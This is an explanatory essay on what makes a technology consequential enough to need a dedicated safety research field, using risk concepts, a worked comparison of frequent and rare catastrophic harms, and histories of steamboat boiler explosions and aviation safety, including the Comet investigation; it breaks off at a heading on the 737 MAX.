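# What makes a technology consequential enough to warrant a dedicated safety research field

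## What a safety research field is and why one might be needed

A safety research field is a lasting community of researchers, with its own methods, institutions and funding, whose main work is to understand and reduce the harm that one technology can do. Nuclear power and aviation have such fields. Ladders, toasters and lawnmowers do not, although they injure people every year. Their manufacturers make them safe enough to sell, and courts, insurers and general regulators deal with the failures. Researchers and funders have more recently built a field around artificial intelligence (AI), and people disagree about whether it needs one. Since steamboat boilers began to explode in the early nineteenth century, governments and engineers have faced the question of when these ordinary arrangements are no longer enough for a technology.

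Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use the word "field" more loosely, for "any recognizably cohesive community of researchers engaged in inquiry into a subject matter". By that definition, a dozen engineers who meet once a year to discuss lift cables would count as a field. The stricter definition also requires money, institutions and work that continues beyond any single project, and a society has to decide whether to provide these.

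### Hazard, risk and safety engineering

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe product still carries some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society.

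Britain's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, uses similar terms. In its *Risk Lexicon* (2021), the level of a hazard rises with the number of people it could affect, and the severity of an injury depends partly on whether the victim can recover. Scale and irreversibility, which people often cite as grounds for treating a technology specially, are therefore already considered when assessing ordinary products such as hairdryers. The harder question is whether harm can be so widespread and irreversible that this kind of assessment stops working.

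Many specialists use "risk" to mean a single number, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, often measured in deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. On this measure, a 1 in 100 chance of 500 deaths is a risk of five deaths. Specialists can then compare very different dangers, but only by treating that remote chance as equal to the certain loss of five people.

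Safety engineering is the practice of designing and running systems so that they do less harm. It has three main principles. Engineers can remove a hazard altogether, for instance by replacing a flammable material with one that does not burn. They can build in a safety factor, so that a bridge can hold two or three times the heaviest load they expect. Or they can set up several barriers, so that if one fails, another still works. All these measures also give some protection against events whose probability nobody has been able to estimate.

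### How most products become safe

The maker's own engineers start the work, following an iterative process set out in an ISO/IEC guide. They identify the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. They list the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal, then estimate the risk from each, partly by comparison with similar products. If a risk is intolerable, they change the design and repeat the process.

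The loop continues after the product reaches the market. Before airbags came into wide use around 1990, engineers had tested them in many kinds of crashes, using dummies that represented infants, pregnant women and others. Airbags still injured many people, mostly in minor ways. Engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and milder.

Outside the firm, standards spread what one manufacturer has learned to others, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that regulators often adopt them as rules. Insurers charge higher premiums where they expect higher claims. Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for the harm their products cause, which gives them a reason to take care even when no official understands the product.

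The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability is enough: whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits the common case, in which the firm knows its product best and can afford the damages. It works less well when the damages exceed the firm's assets or when victims cannot trace the harm to its source. Regulation avoids those two problems, but the regulator has to know how large the risk is. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

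Lawsuits and regulation both depend on knowledge that somebody already has. If neither the maker nor the regulator can estimate a risk, lawsuits can only punish harm after it happens, and regulators have to guess what rules to set. Research could supply the missing knowledge, but it doesn't follow that this research needs its own field.

### Regulation, research and a separate community

A government worried about a technology has to decide whether to regulate it, whether to fund research on its safety, and whether to help build a separate community for that research, with its own jobs, journals and training. People often conflate these decisions, but an argument for one may give little support to the others.

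Regulators don't need new research when a hazard is plain and the remedy is known, as with a rule about the spacing of the bars on a baby's cot. Research can make sense without regulation if the hazard is uncertain. When Hansen and Tickner reviewed the evidence on mobile phones for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, most expert bodies had concluded that phones probably do no harm in the first ten years of use. Many still recommended studies of longer use because chronic diseases take so long to appear.

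Research can also be large and well funded without a new community to do it. When Americans disputed the damage from acid rain, Congress authorised a ten-year research programme, and an office coordinated the work across six federal agencies, including NASA. Much safety work happens inside the discipline that builds the technology. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (Van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021) describes how eight branches of engineering, from construction to software, each handle safety in their own way. There is also a general science of safety, whose journal, *Safety Science*, began in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents*. *Collaboration networks evolution of Safety Science from 1976 to 2019* (Goerlandt, Li and Reniers, 2022) counts 4,004 papers in the journal and finds a core community that had grown steadily, surrounded by many small groups of authors with no connection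 to one another. A separate field for one technology has to offer something that neither the technology's own engineers nor these generalists can.

A safety research field helps mostly through its effects on people and incentives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's work, and whom officials treat as experts. A community that can train its own successors can keep working on a problem for decades, including those in which nothing goes wrong. The drawback is isolation. Transformer's recent *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who feared disaster from AI escaped the baggage of academia by building an intellectual world of their own, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

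Funders can create such communities on purpose. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, studied eight cases of early growth in fields of research and advocacy and found that obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. The cases included geriatrics and bioethics, as well as cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Since funders can produce conferences and professorships in this way, their existence is weak evidence that a subject needed them.

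### Six candidate reasons

Scale is how many people a technology could harm and how badly. It has two measures, the total harm per year and the harm from the worst possible single event. A technology may score high on only the first, killing thousands of people a year even though no single accident could kill more than a few dozen. A high yearly total is a strong reason to act but a weaker reason to create a dedicated research field, because frequent accidents are easy to notice and study.

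Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm can't be undone. Every death is irreversible, so an argument based on irreversibility has to be about something larger, such as the loss of a species or of a society's ability to recover. Releasing a technology can also be irreversible. Nobody can recall an organism that has spread in the wild the way a manufacturer can recall a car seat. Since 1974, economists have modelled how the prospect of learning more should affect an irreversible choice.

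Generality is the range of tasks and sectors in which people use a technology. If hospitals, banks and power grids all depend on the same component, one flaw in it can appear in all of them at once, while each regulator sees only its own sector. It is debatable whether this calls for one field or for many specialists who each know a sector well.

Most technologies have become safer by trial and error, as people used them, studied the accidents and corrected the faults. This fails if even the first serious accident would be unacceptable, as the physicist Edward Teller argued about nuclear reactors. It also fails if accidents are too rare to learn from. Of the six reasons, the failure of trial and error bears most directly on research because it concerns how people can find out what is safe.

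External harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the technology. Buyers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to make it safer. Someone living downwind of a factory has no such influence. The usual remedies are liability and regulation. External harm becomes a reason for publicly funded research when the makers also have too little reason to find out what harm they do.

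The last reason combines leverage and neglectedness. Leverage is how far work done now can foreseeably change how a technology turns out, and neglectedness is how little effort already goes into a problem compared with its size. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses a similar idea to estimate the good that one more worker or dollar does. It multiplies the scale of the problem, the share of it that a given increase in effort would solve, and how neglected it is. Ageing scores very high on scale because almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from it in some way. Few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is extremely hard to solve, so the neglect may be reasonable. 80,000 Hours therefore counts neglect in a problem's favour only when others neglect it for bad reasons.

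Safety research has more leverage early, when designs are still easy to change, but that is also when researchers know least about what to change. Engineers call this the Collingridge dilemma. Van Gelder and colleagues describe it as people becoming more familiar with a technology and its risks as it develops, but less able to control it.

### Two technologies with the same expected deaths

Suppose technology A kills 1,000 people every year, while technology B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million. B's expected deaths are also 1,000 a year (10,000,000 ÷ 10,000), so the two are equal by the single-number measure of risk.

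The ordinary loop works for A, despite a terrible total of about 10,000 deaths after ten years. Investigators can sort the deaths by cause, change the design and count again. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance alone moves the yearly figure by about 32 in either direction, so a measure that saves 100 lives a year will show up in the figures within a few years.

For B, the chance of ten years without an accident is 0.9999 to the tenth power, or 99.9%. If B were ten times as dangerous, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, it would still be 99.0%. Someone who began by thinking the two accident rates equally likely should, after ten years without an accident, raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 50.2%.

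If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest yearly chance consistent with the quiet record at the usual 95% level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong. B would need 30,000 quiet years to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. Ten years are too few for the 3/*n* approximation, and the exact formula gives a limit of about 26% a year.

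Planning for that upper limit would justify closing almost anything, because a 26% annual chance of 10 million deaths is an expected toll of 2.6 million a year. The 26% reflects only how short the record is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds of this kind can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend starting from whatever else is known.

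For B, "whatever else" has to come from research done before any accident. Engineers can measure how often parts fail, work out which combinations of failures would be fatal, study near misses, test components to destruction and model the physics. Each method can mislead. If a plant has three safety valves and each fails once in 1,000 demands, multiplication gives one chance in a billion that all three fail together, but a single fire, or the same maintenance mistake on each valve, could disable them all. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* holds that probabilities are always unavailable for a future technology whose basic structure differs from that of everything already in use. The figure of 1 in 10,000 in the example is an assumption. In practice, researchers would have to estimate it, and they might be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

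B's makers could do safety research themselves, and safety factors and barriers help even where nobody knows the odds, so the case for a separate community also depends on the makers' incentives. Say a company is worth $10 billion and damages are $1 million per death. If it makes A, it faces claims of $1 billion every year and has a strong reason to hire safety researchers. If it makes B, the disaster would bring claims of $10 trillion, of which it could pay only a thousandth before going bankrupt. Its expected liability is therefore $1 million a year, against expected harm of $1 billion. A regulator could order the company to do more, but would first need someone outside the company who can judge whether the work is any good. This is the example's best argument for a separate field, and it depends on both the lack of accidents and the lack of incentive.

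### Two ways to be wrong

Any criterion for founding safety fields can produce a false positive, recommending a field that a technology does not need, or a false negative, missing one that it does. Scientists guard mainly against false positives because they do not want to accept an effect that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which avoiding a false negative matters more. If mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it faulty.

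Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation and found that only four deserved the description: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, contrary to critics of precaution, who argue that false alarms are common and expensive.

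The count does not support so strong a conclusion. An unsettled case could not qualify as a false alarm, because the definition required high confidence that the danger was absent. The 88 were also a list of complaints, which cannot show how often regulation in general is needless. The definition excluded decisions merely to study a risk, so the count does not show how often anyone has founded a research field for a danger that did not exist.

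A needless field wastes money and talent and may lend authority to needless rules, while the lack of a needed field may lead to 10 million deaths. But a large possible loss is not enough to justify a field, which must also reduce the risk. If research on B costs $100 million a year and lowers the chance of the accident by a tenth, it saves 100 expected lives a year at $1 million each. If it lowers the chance by one part in 10,000, each expected life saved costs $1 billion, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else.

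With A, we could tell fairly soon from the yearly deaths which of these was closer to the truth. But the death count for B after ten years would almost certainly be zero with or without the field, so it couldn't settle a disagreement between a critic who called the field a waste and a founder who credited it with preventing deaths.

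## Steamboat boilers, 1816–1860

Like technology A in the example, steamboat boilers killed people often enough for anyone to study the accidents, yet after decades of explosions the cause was still unsettled. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened in June 1816, near Marietta, Ohio. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites the historian Louis Hunter's estimate that about 3,270 people had died by 1848. The Commissioner of Patents counted fewer deaths over the same period, with 2,562 people killed and 2,097 injured in 233 explosions. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson repeats this count in an essay on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

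A steamboat boiler was a closed iron cylinder, partly filled with water, with a firebox at one end and flues that carried the hot gases through the water. James Watt had kept his engines at low pressure because he feared explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were cheaper to run and more powerful. These engines suited the Ohio, the Mississippi and the other western rivers, where fuel was plentiful but money and skilled labour were scarce. A large boat might have seven boilers, each 32 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick.

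Builders added safety valves to let out excess steam, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson says this happened because engineers understood the engine far better than the boiler, and because crews under pressure to get more work done overrode the safety devices. Investigators learned little from the accidents because the people standing nearest the boiler usually died, and survivors either had not noticed what went wrong or had reason to deny it.

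### The first federal research grant

On 24 February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst as the boat was leaving the landing at Memphis. The Washington National Intelligencer's *Horrible Disaster* put the number of passengers at about 410. Estimates of the death toll range from 33 to 60, according to Blanchard's *1830 — Feb 24, steamboat Helen McGregor boiler explosion*. In May the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, how to prevent such accidents. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them.

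The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the "mechanic arts", had just appointed its own committee on explosions. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the committee planned only to send out questionnaires, because the Institute had recently asked its supporters to pay for a study of waterwheels. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered money for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

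The waterwheel study had also raised about $1,500, but from mill owners and others who stood to gain from more efficient wheels. According to Jansen's biography *Alexander Dallas Bache*, the boiler committee chose not to rely on industry's money, so nobody found out whether boat owners would have paid for research on safety as mill owners had for research on efficiency.

### What the experiments found

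Between 1831 and 1836 the team tested the theories of the time one by one. They built a glass boiler 14 inches long, so that they could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long, set in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and gauges.

The team found that water inside a hot boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. One popular theory had attributed explosions to hydrogen produced this way.

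Another theory was that the steam in a boiler running low on water grew so hot that any water sprayed into it would flash into more steam and burst the boiler. When the team injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water.

Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team gradually raised the pressure in test boilers at an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, and the boilers still exploded. A British parliamentary committee had already identified a gradual rise in pressure as a cause in 1817, but the idea had not gained wide acceptance.

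A boiler burst when the pressure inside exceeded what its metal could withstand. Low water made this more likely in two ways. Metal that the water no longer covered overheated and weakened, and if water then washed back over the hot metal, it could produce steam faster than the safety valve could release it. Most explosions happened at or near docks, partly because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Passengers crowding to one side could also tilt the boat and drain the water from the higher boilers.

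The team also tested safety devices, including the alloy plates that French law required, which were meant to melt when a boiler overheated. They found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, making it less reliable, and Bache proposed enclosing it in a tube to protect it from the pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper, the first research of its kind in the United States.

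The general report of 1836 ended with a draft bill for Congress. The bill proposed inspections, licences for engineers, penalties for negligence, and two safety valves on each boiler, one out of the engineer's reach. The committee thought it impractical to insist that engineers learn the science of steam, so the law would have to enforce safe procedures.

Some of these remedies were much older than the research. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended a second, locked safety valve and pressure tests for boilers, similar to those for gun barrels. The panel reached no definite conclusion about why boilers exploded. The state legislature ignored its advice, which could have been followed without knowing the cause.

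### Two laws and a slow report

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, only after another disaster. The Senate had approved a bill in January, but the House did not act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April, killing 151 people by the count Langlois and colleagues use.

The law was weak. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who earned $5 per inspection from the boat's owner and had no criteria to apply. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard. The law did not require a pressure test, the only practical way to find a boiler's hidden weaknesses. It did make an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid. Shavell later found that liability works badly when the people who cause harm are unlikely to be sued or unable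 to pay.

Opponents of regulation argued that owners and crews had every reason to be careful. The Senate committee replied that insurance protected the owner without making passengers safer, and that engineers grew so used to danger that they stopped noticing it. Passengers could not judge the danger either. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one safety bill, said that he always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order, and that he had never had an accident. The answer would have told him little, since even an inspector could not see a hidden flaw. Because passengers chose to buy tickets, the harm to them was not strictly external, but they could not tell which boats to avoid.

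The research was slow to reach the people who could use it. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The 1840 Senate report still blamed explosions partly on spray flashing into steam, a theory the Institute had refuted. When the Commissioner of Patents investigated explosions again in 1848, he included long abstracts of the Institute's work, which was more than ten years old. The government issued his report in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies. The boiler study was a single project and did not create a safety research field. Bache left for Europe in 1836, and the last of the Institute's reports came out in 1837.

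After more disasters, Congress passed a stronger law in 1852 that created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors could order changes and license engineers and pilots. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. Every year, inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law also required a locked safety valve and an adequate water supply for the boilers. Western boat owners supported much of the law, including the licensing, partly because the government would now pay for the inspections.

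### Was the unregulated system failing?

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that unregulated steamboats killed so many people that public anger, together with the arguments of scientists and engineers, overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues doubted the first part of this account, asking whether boilers were in fact becoming more dangerous before the government stepped in.

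Their working paper covers explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Denault had corrected the old counts against directories of steamboats and updated estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Dividing deaths by person-miles (one person travelling one mile) gives the risk of a journey. These are simple averages of their yearly figures:

| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
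|---|---:|---:|
| 1825–1829 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1830–1834 | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| 1835–1839 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 1840–1844 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| 1845–1849 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 1850–1852 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 1853–1855 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 1856–1860 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The death rate fell about eightfold between the first five years and the last five, but travel grew about thirtyfold, so the number of deaths rose from 88 to 402. Each explosion also killed more people, about 16 on average instead of 5, as boats became larger and more crowded. The public read about more and bigger disasters while each journey became safer. Hunter thought the shock of individual disasters moved legislators more than any calculation of total losses or relative risks, an effect psychologists later studied.

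Langlois and colleagues credit much of the improvement to craftsmen who made many small changes to engines and boilers. Shortly before 1852, for example, boats began to adopt a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was docked. More boats also came to have a single owner, who had more reason to supervise the crew than someone with a small share. This trial and error reduced explosions even while most of the people involved misunderstood what caused them.

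The figures support this account better for explosions than for deaths. Explosions per mile fell about fivefold before the 1852 law. The death rate was no lower in the 1830s than in the late 1820s, dropped sharply around 1840, and had risen again by 1850–1852.

To separate the laws' effects from the general trend, the economists used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They accounted for time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. The years after the 1852 law had about 65% fewer explosions per mile, and about 83% fewer deaths, than the other factors would predict.

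They also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. Multiplying their projected rate by the miles travelled gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap was widest in 1853 and had narrowed greatly by 1860, so the law may mainly have sped up improvements that would have happened anyway.

The timing is less certain than these numbers suggest. When the economists moved the assumed date of the change to 1854 or 1856, they still found a significant but weaker drop. They found none for 1848 or 1850. Something clearly improved in the early 1850s, but with only 36 yearly figures it is hard to distinguish the effect of the new law from that of the new pumps and gauges that were spreading at about the same time.

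### Research or rules?

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research and the spread of its results may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their evidence is thin. Their regression doesn't include a measure of research, and if the 10,000 copies of 1849 had made the difference, the improvement should have begun in 1850. But average explosions per mile were only slightly lower in 1850–1852 than in 1845–1849, and average deaths per mile were higher. Langlois and colleagues themselves attribute the later drop largely to the law, especially its pressure tests.

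Research may have helped to produce that law. The Institute's study influenced the debate in Congress, and the 1852 system of licences and inspections resembled the Institute's draft bill. The experiments also showed that explosions had ordinary, preventable causes, which weakened the idea that they were an unavoidable result of using steam power. But the pressure test and the locked valve had been proposed by 1817, so the research probably did more to make regulation acceptable than to discover what the rules should be.

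Official backing did not guarantee that a technical remedy worked. After 1852 the Treasury introduced the Evans patent safety guard, which *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure of scientific technology.

Boilers on land offer a rough comparison, because the Institute's findings applied to them too, but Congress did not extend the 1852 rules to locomotives or factories, whose boilers went on exploding. Britain enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century. In 1905, Leveson reports, boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The two countries differed in many other ways, but American engineers had had the Institute's research for almost seventy years.

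## Aviation, 1908 to today

On 17 September 1908 a propeller broke on a Wright aeroplane at Fort Myer, Virginia. The crash injured the pilot, Orville Wright, and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered aeroplane accident. The worst air accident since then, a 1977 runway collision between two airliners in Tenerife, killed 583 people. At least 1,100 people died when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865. Yet boilers had received only one short programme of federal research by the time of the 1852 law, while aviation has permanent laboratories, professional accident investigators and shared data covering most of the world.

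### Research, rules and investigations

Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915 because American aircraft had fallen behind Europe's, and safety was not its main purpose. Its engineers worked on lift, drag and engines, but they also studied ice, gusts and spins because aircraft had to be safe to be useful. In the late 1920s, a NACA committee drew up a common method for classifying accidents. Safety research developed within the larger programme of flight research and used the same staff and wind tunnels.

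The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating crashes. Aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for the law because they expected few people to buy tickets while the public thought flying was deadly. Steamboat owners, by contrast, had refused to help the Treasury's investigators in 1830. The department's aviation branch was a forerunner of today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

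Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in 1944. It requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes there and people die, and it lets the country that registered the aircraft send observers. An annex first adopted in 1951 sets out how to investigate. Under its current text, the sole aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, which courts can still do separately. This is meant to make pilots, mechanics and manufacturers franker with investigators than the survivors of boiler explosions were.

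Many countries fall short of these obligations. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, found that only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced reports that met them. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states, and 19% in Africa (IATA, 2026).

### The Comet crashes

In May 1952, the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. Each flight loaded and then unloaded the cabin wall. Metal that is loaded repeatedly can crack under a load it would easily carry once, which engineers call fatigue.

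British rules required a cabin test at one and a third times the working pressure, but de Havilland tested sections of the Comet's cabin at twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on certifying aircraft, believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. When doubts arose in 1953, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a section it had already tested. A crack opened at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its life, so this seemed an ample margin.

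On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights at once. According to the court of inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board listed every cause it could think of, judged fire the most likely, and ordered dozens of precautions. It ordered no changes to the cabin's main structure because the 18,000 cycles seemed to rule out fatigue there. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody knew why the aircraft had crashed. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Four days later the government announced that it had withdrawn the Comet's certificate.

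The government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a state laboratory whose earlier work on the Comet had been limited to advice on the wings. On 18 April its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue. The method was much like the boiler test in the 1852 steamboat law. The team filled the cabin with water, then pumped in more to raise the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a cabin full of it splits fairly gently, whereas one full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. The team placed the cabin inside a tank and filled both together so that the weight of the water would not distort the cabin.

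The tests began in early June on a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. The team raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate more flights, and bent the wings to simulate gusts. After another 1,830 cycles, 3,060 in all, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Algae in the water had stained the metal there, which showed that a small crack had been there for several cycles before it suddenly spread.

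Strain gauges then showed why. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal. At the edge, where the crack began, the stress was probably over 40,000, in an alloy that breaks at about 65,000.

The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet, but investigators needed the wreck to establish whether it had done so at Elba. The Royal Navy searched the seabed with underwater television and had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. Paint from the cabin had smeared across the wings in a pattern possible only if the wings were whole when the cabin burst. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of a small window over a radio aerial. The Naples wreck lay about 1,000 metres down,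 too deep to recover, and the court said only that the cause of that crash was possibly the same.

Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, had doubts about fatigue as the cause. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. If 3,000 flights was a typical life, it seemed unlikely that both would fail so early. Farnborough's head of structures replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by nine to one, while these three differed by little more than three to one. Tye could not suggest another cause, and the court accepted fatigue as the explanation for Elba.

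De Havilland's own test had come out much better, but on a section the company had earlier loaded to twice its working pressure. That load permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there in later cycles. The section therefore resisted fatigue better than any Comet that carried passengers. The court thought this explained at least part of the difference, and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats it as the main reason.

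The Board decided to require two airframes of each new type, one for tests under steady loads and one for fatigue tests. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. De Havilland promised thicker skin and redesigned windows.

Aircraft design also changed more broadly. The Comet was a "safe-life" aircraft, meaning that engineers estimated how long each critical part would last and planned to repair or replace it before then. In a "fail-safe" design, engineers assume that a part may crack and arrange for others to carry its load. Boeing and other manufacturers were already designing aircraft this way before the Comet investigation. Later standards combined the two approaches, and an aircraft must now be able to fly safely with certain kinds of damage until the next inspection.

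### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (2016), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an identical clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had reported the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

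The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) replaced it in 1976, run by NASA, which had absorbed NACA in 1958. According to the pilots' association AOPA, having NASA run the system separates the people who report mistakes from the officials who punish them. Anyone involved in a flight can file a report. Those who file within ten days get limited immunity from FAA penalties, and the FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who they are.

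In its first quarter, according to Billings, the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. The FAA and others replied to 108 of them and were acting on 70. Callback's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) counted 338,000 reports in twenty years with no breach of confidentiality, and the total has now passed two million. Because reporting is voluntary, these numbers cannot show how often a given mistake happens or how many crashes the alerts have prevented. But the reports give researchers something to study in years with few crashes, which is why some people want a similar system for AI.

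### The safety record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a commercial flight anywhere in the world. The figures in the left and middle columns come from MIT News' *Study*, and the right-hand column converts them.

| Years | One death per | Deaths per million boardings |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 2.9 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1.3 |
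| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 0.77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 0.37 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 0.13 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 0.07 |

The risk fell about 39-fold, roughly halving every decade. In 2018–2022 it was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China and India, and more than 30 times higher in the rest of the world. Barnett credits better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, along with training and the work of regulators and investigators. The study did not measure how much each contributed, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from safety research.

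IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, 241 of them in a single Air India crash. The average for 2021–2025 was 198 deaths a year. There was one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024. With an average of about six a year, chance alone commonly moves the count by two or three, so the rise from seven to eight is very weak evidence of a change in safety. Aviation began as something like technology A, with plenty of accidents to count, but it is now so safe that one year's crashes are a poor guide to whether it is still improving.

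### Why crashes taught so much

The Comet's flaw was discovered quickly because airliners fly so often. By April 1954, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or about 9,000 flights if they all averaged just under three hours, as the Elba aircraft did. Fatigue probably caused two crashes in that time. In so small a fleet, a flaw that caused crashes a thousand times less often would probably have gone undetected.

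The number of people one air accident could kill was also limited. Officials let the Comet fly again without knowing why it had crashed, in effect testing it on passengers, and 21 people died when it failed again. The court blamed nobody, noting that grounding a whole type of aircraft after one unexplained crash was not normal practice. Keeping a technology in use after an unexplained accident would be indefensible if the next one could kill millions.

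Commercial interest kept the parties cooperating. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, observed in 1984 that people fly less after a large crash, so profits depend on safety. One airline's crash can also drive customers away from its competitors, which gives all airlines a reason to share what they learn. The Air Registration Board's membership reflected these interests, with manufacturers, airlines and insurers each holding four of its 18 seats.

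This interest has limits. The published investigation helped every manufacturer, but de Havilland bore the cost. It took four years to fix the Comet. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* notes that Boeing and Douglas dominated the market by then. The fear of losing passengers also doesn't make all airlines equally careful. *Airline Safety*, a study of jet travel, found that American airlines founded after deregulation together had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones in 1979–1986, although most of the new airlines had no fatal accidents.

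### The 737 MAX

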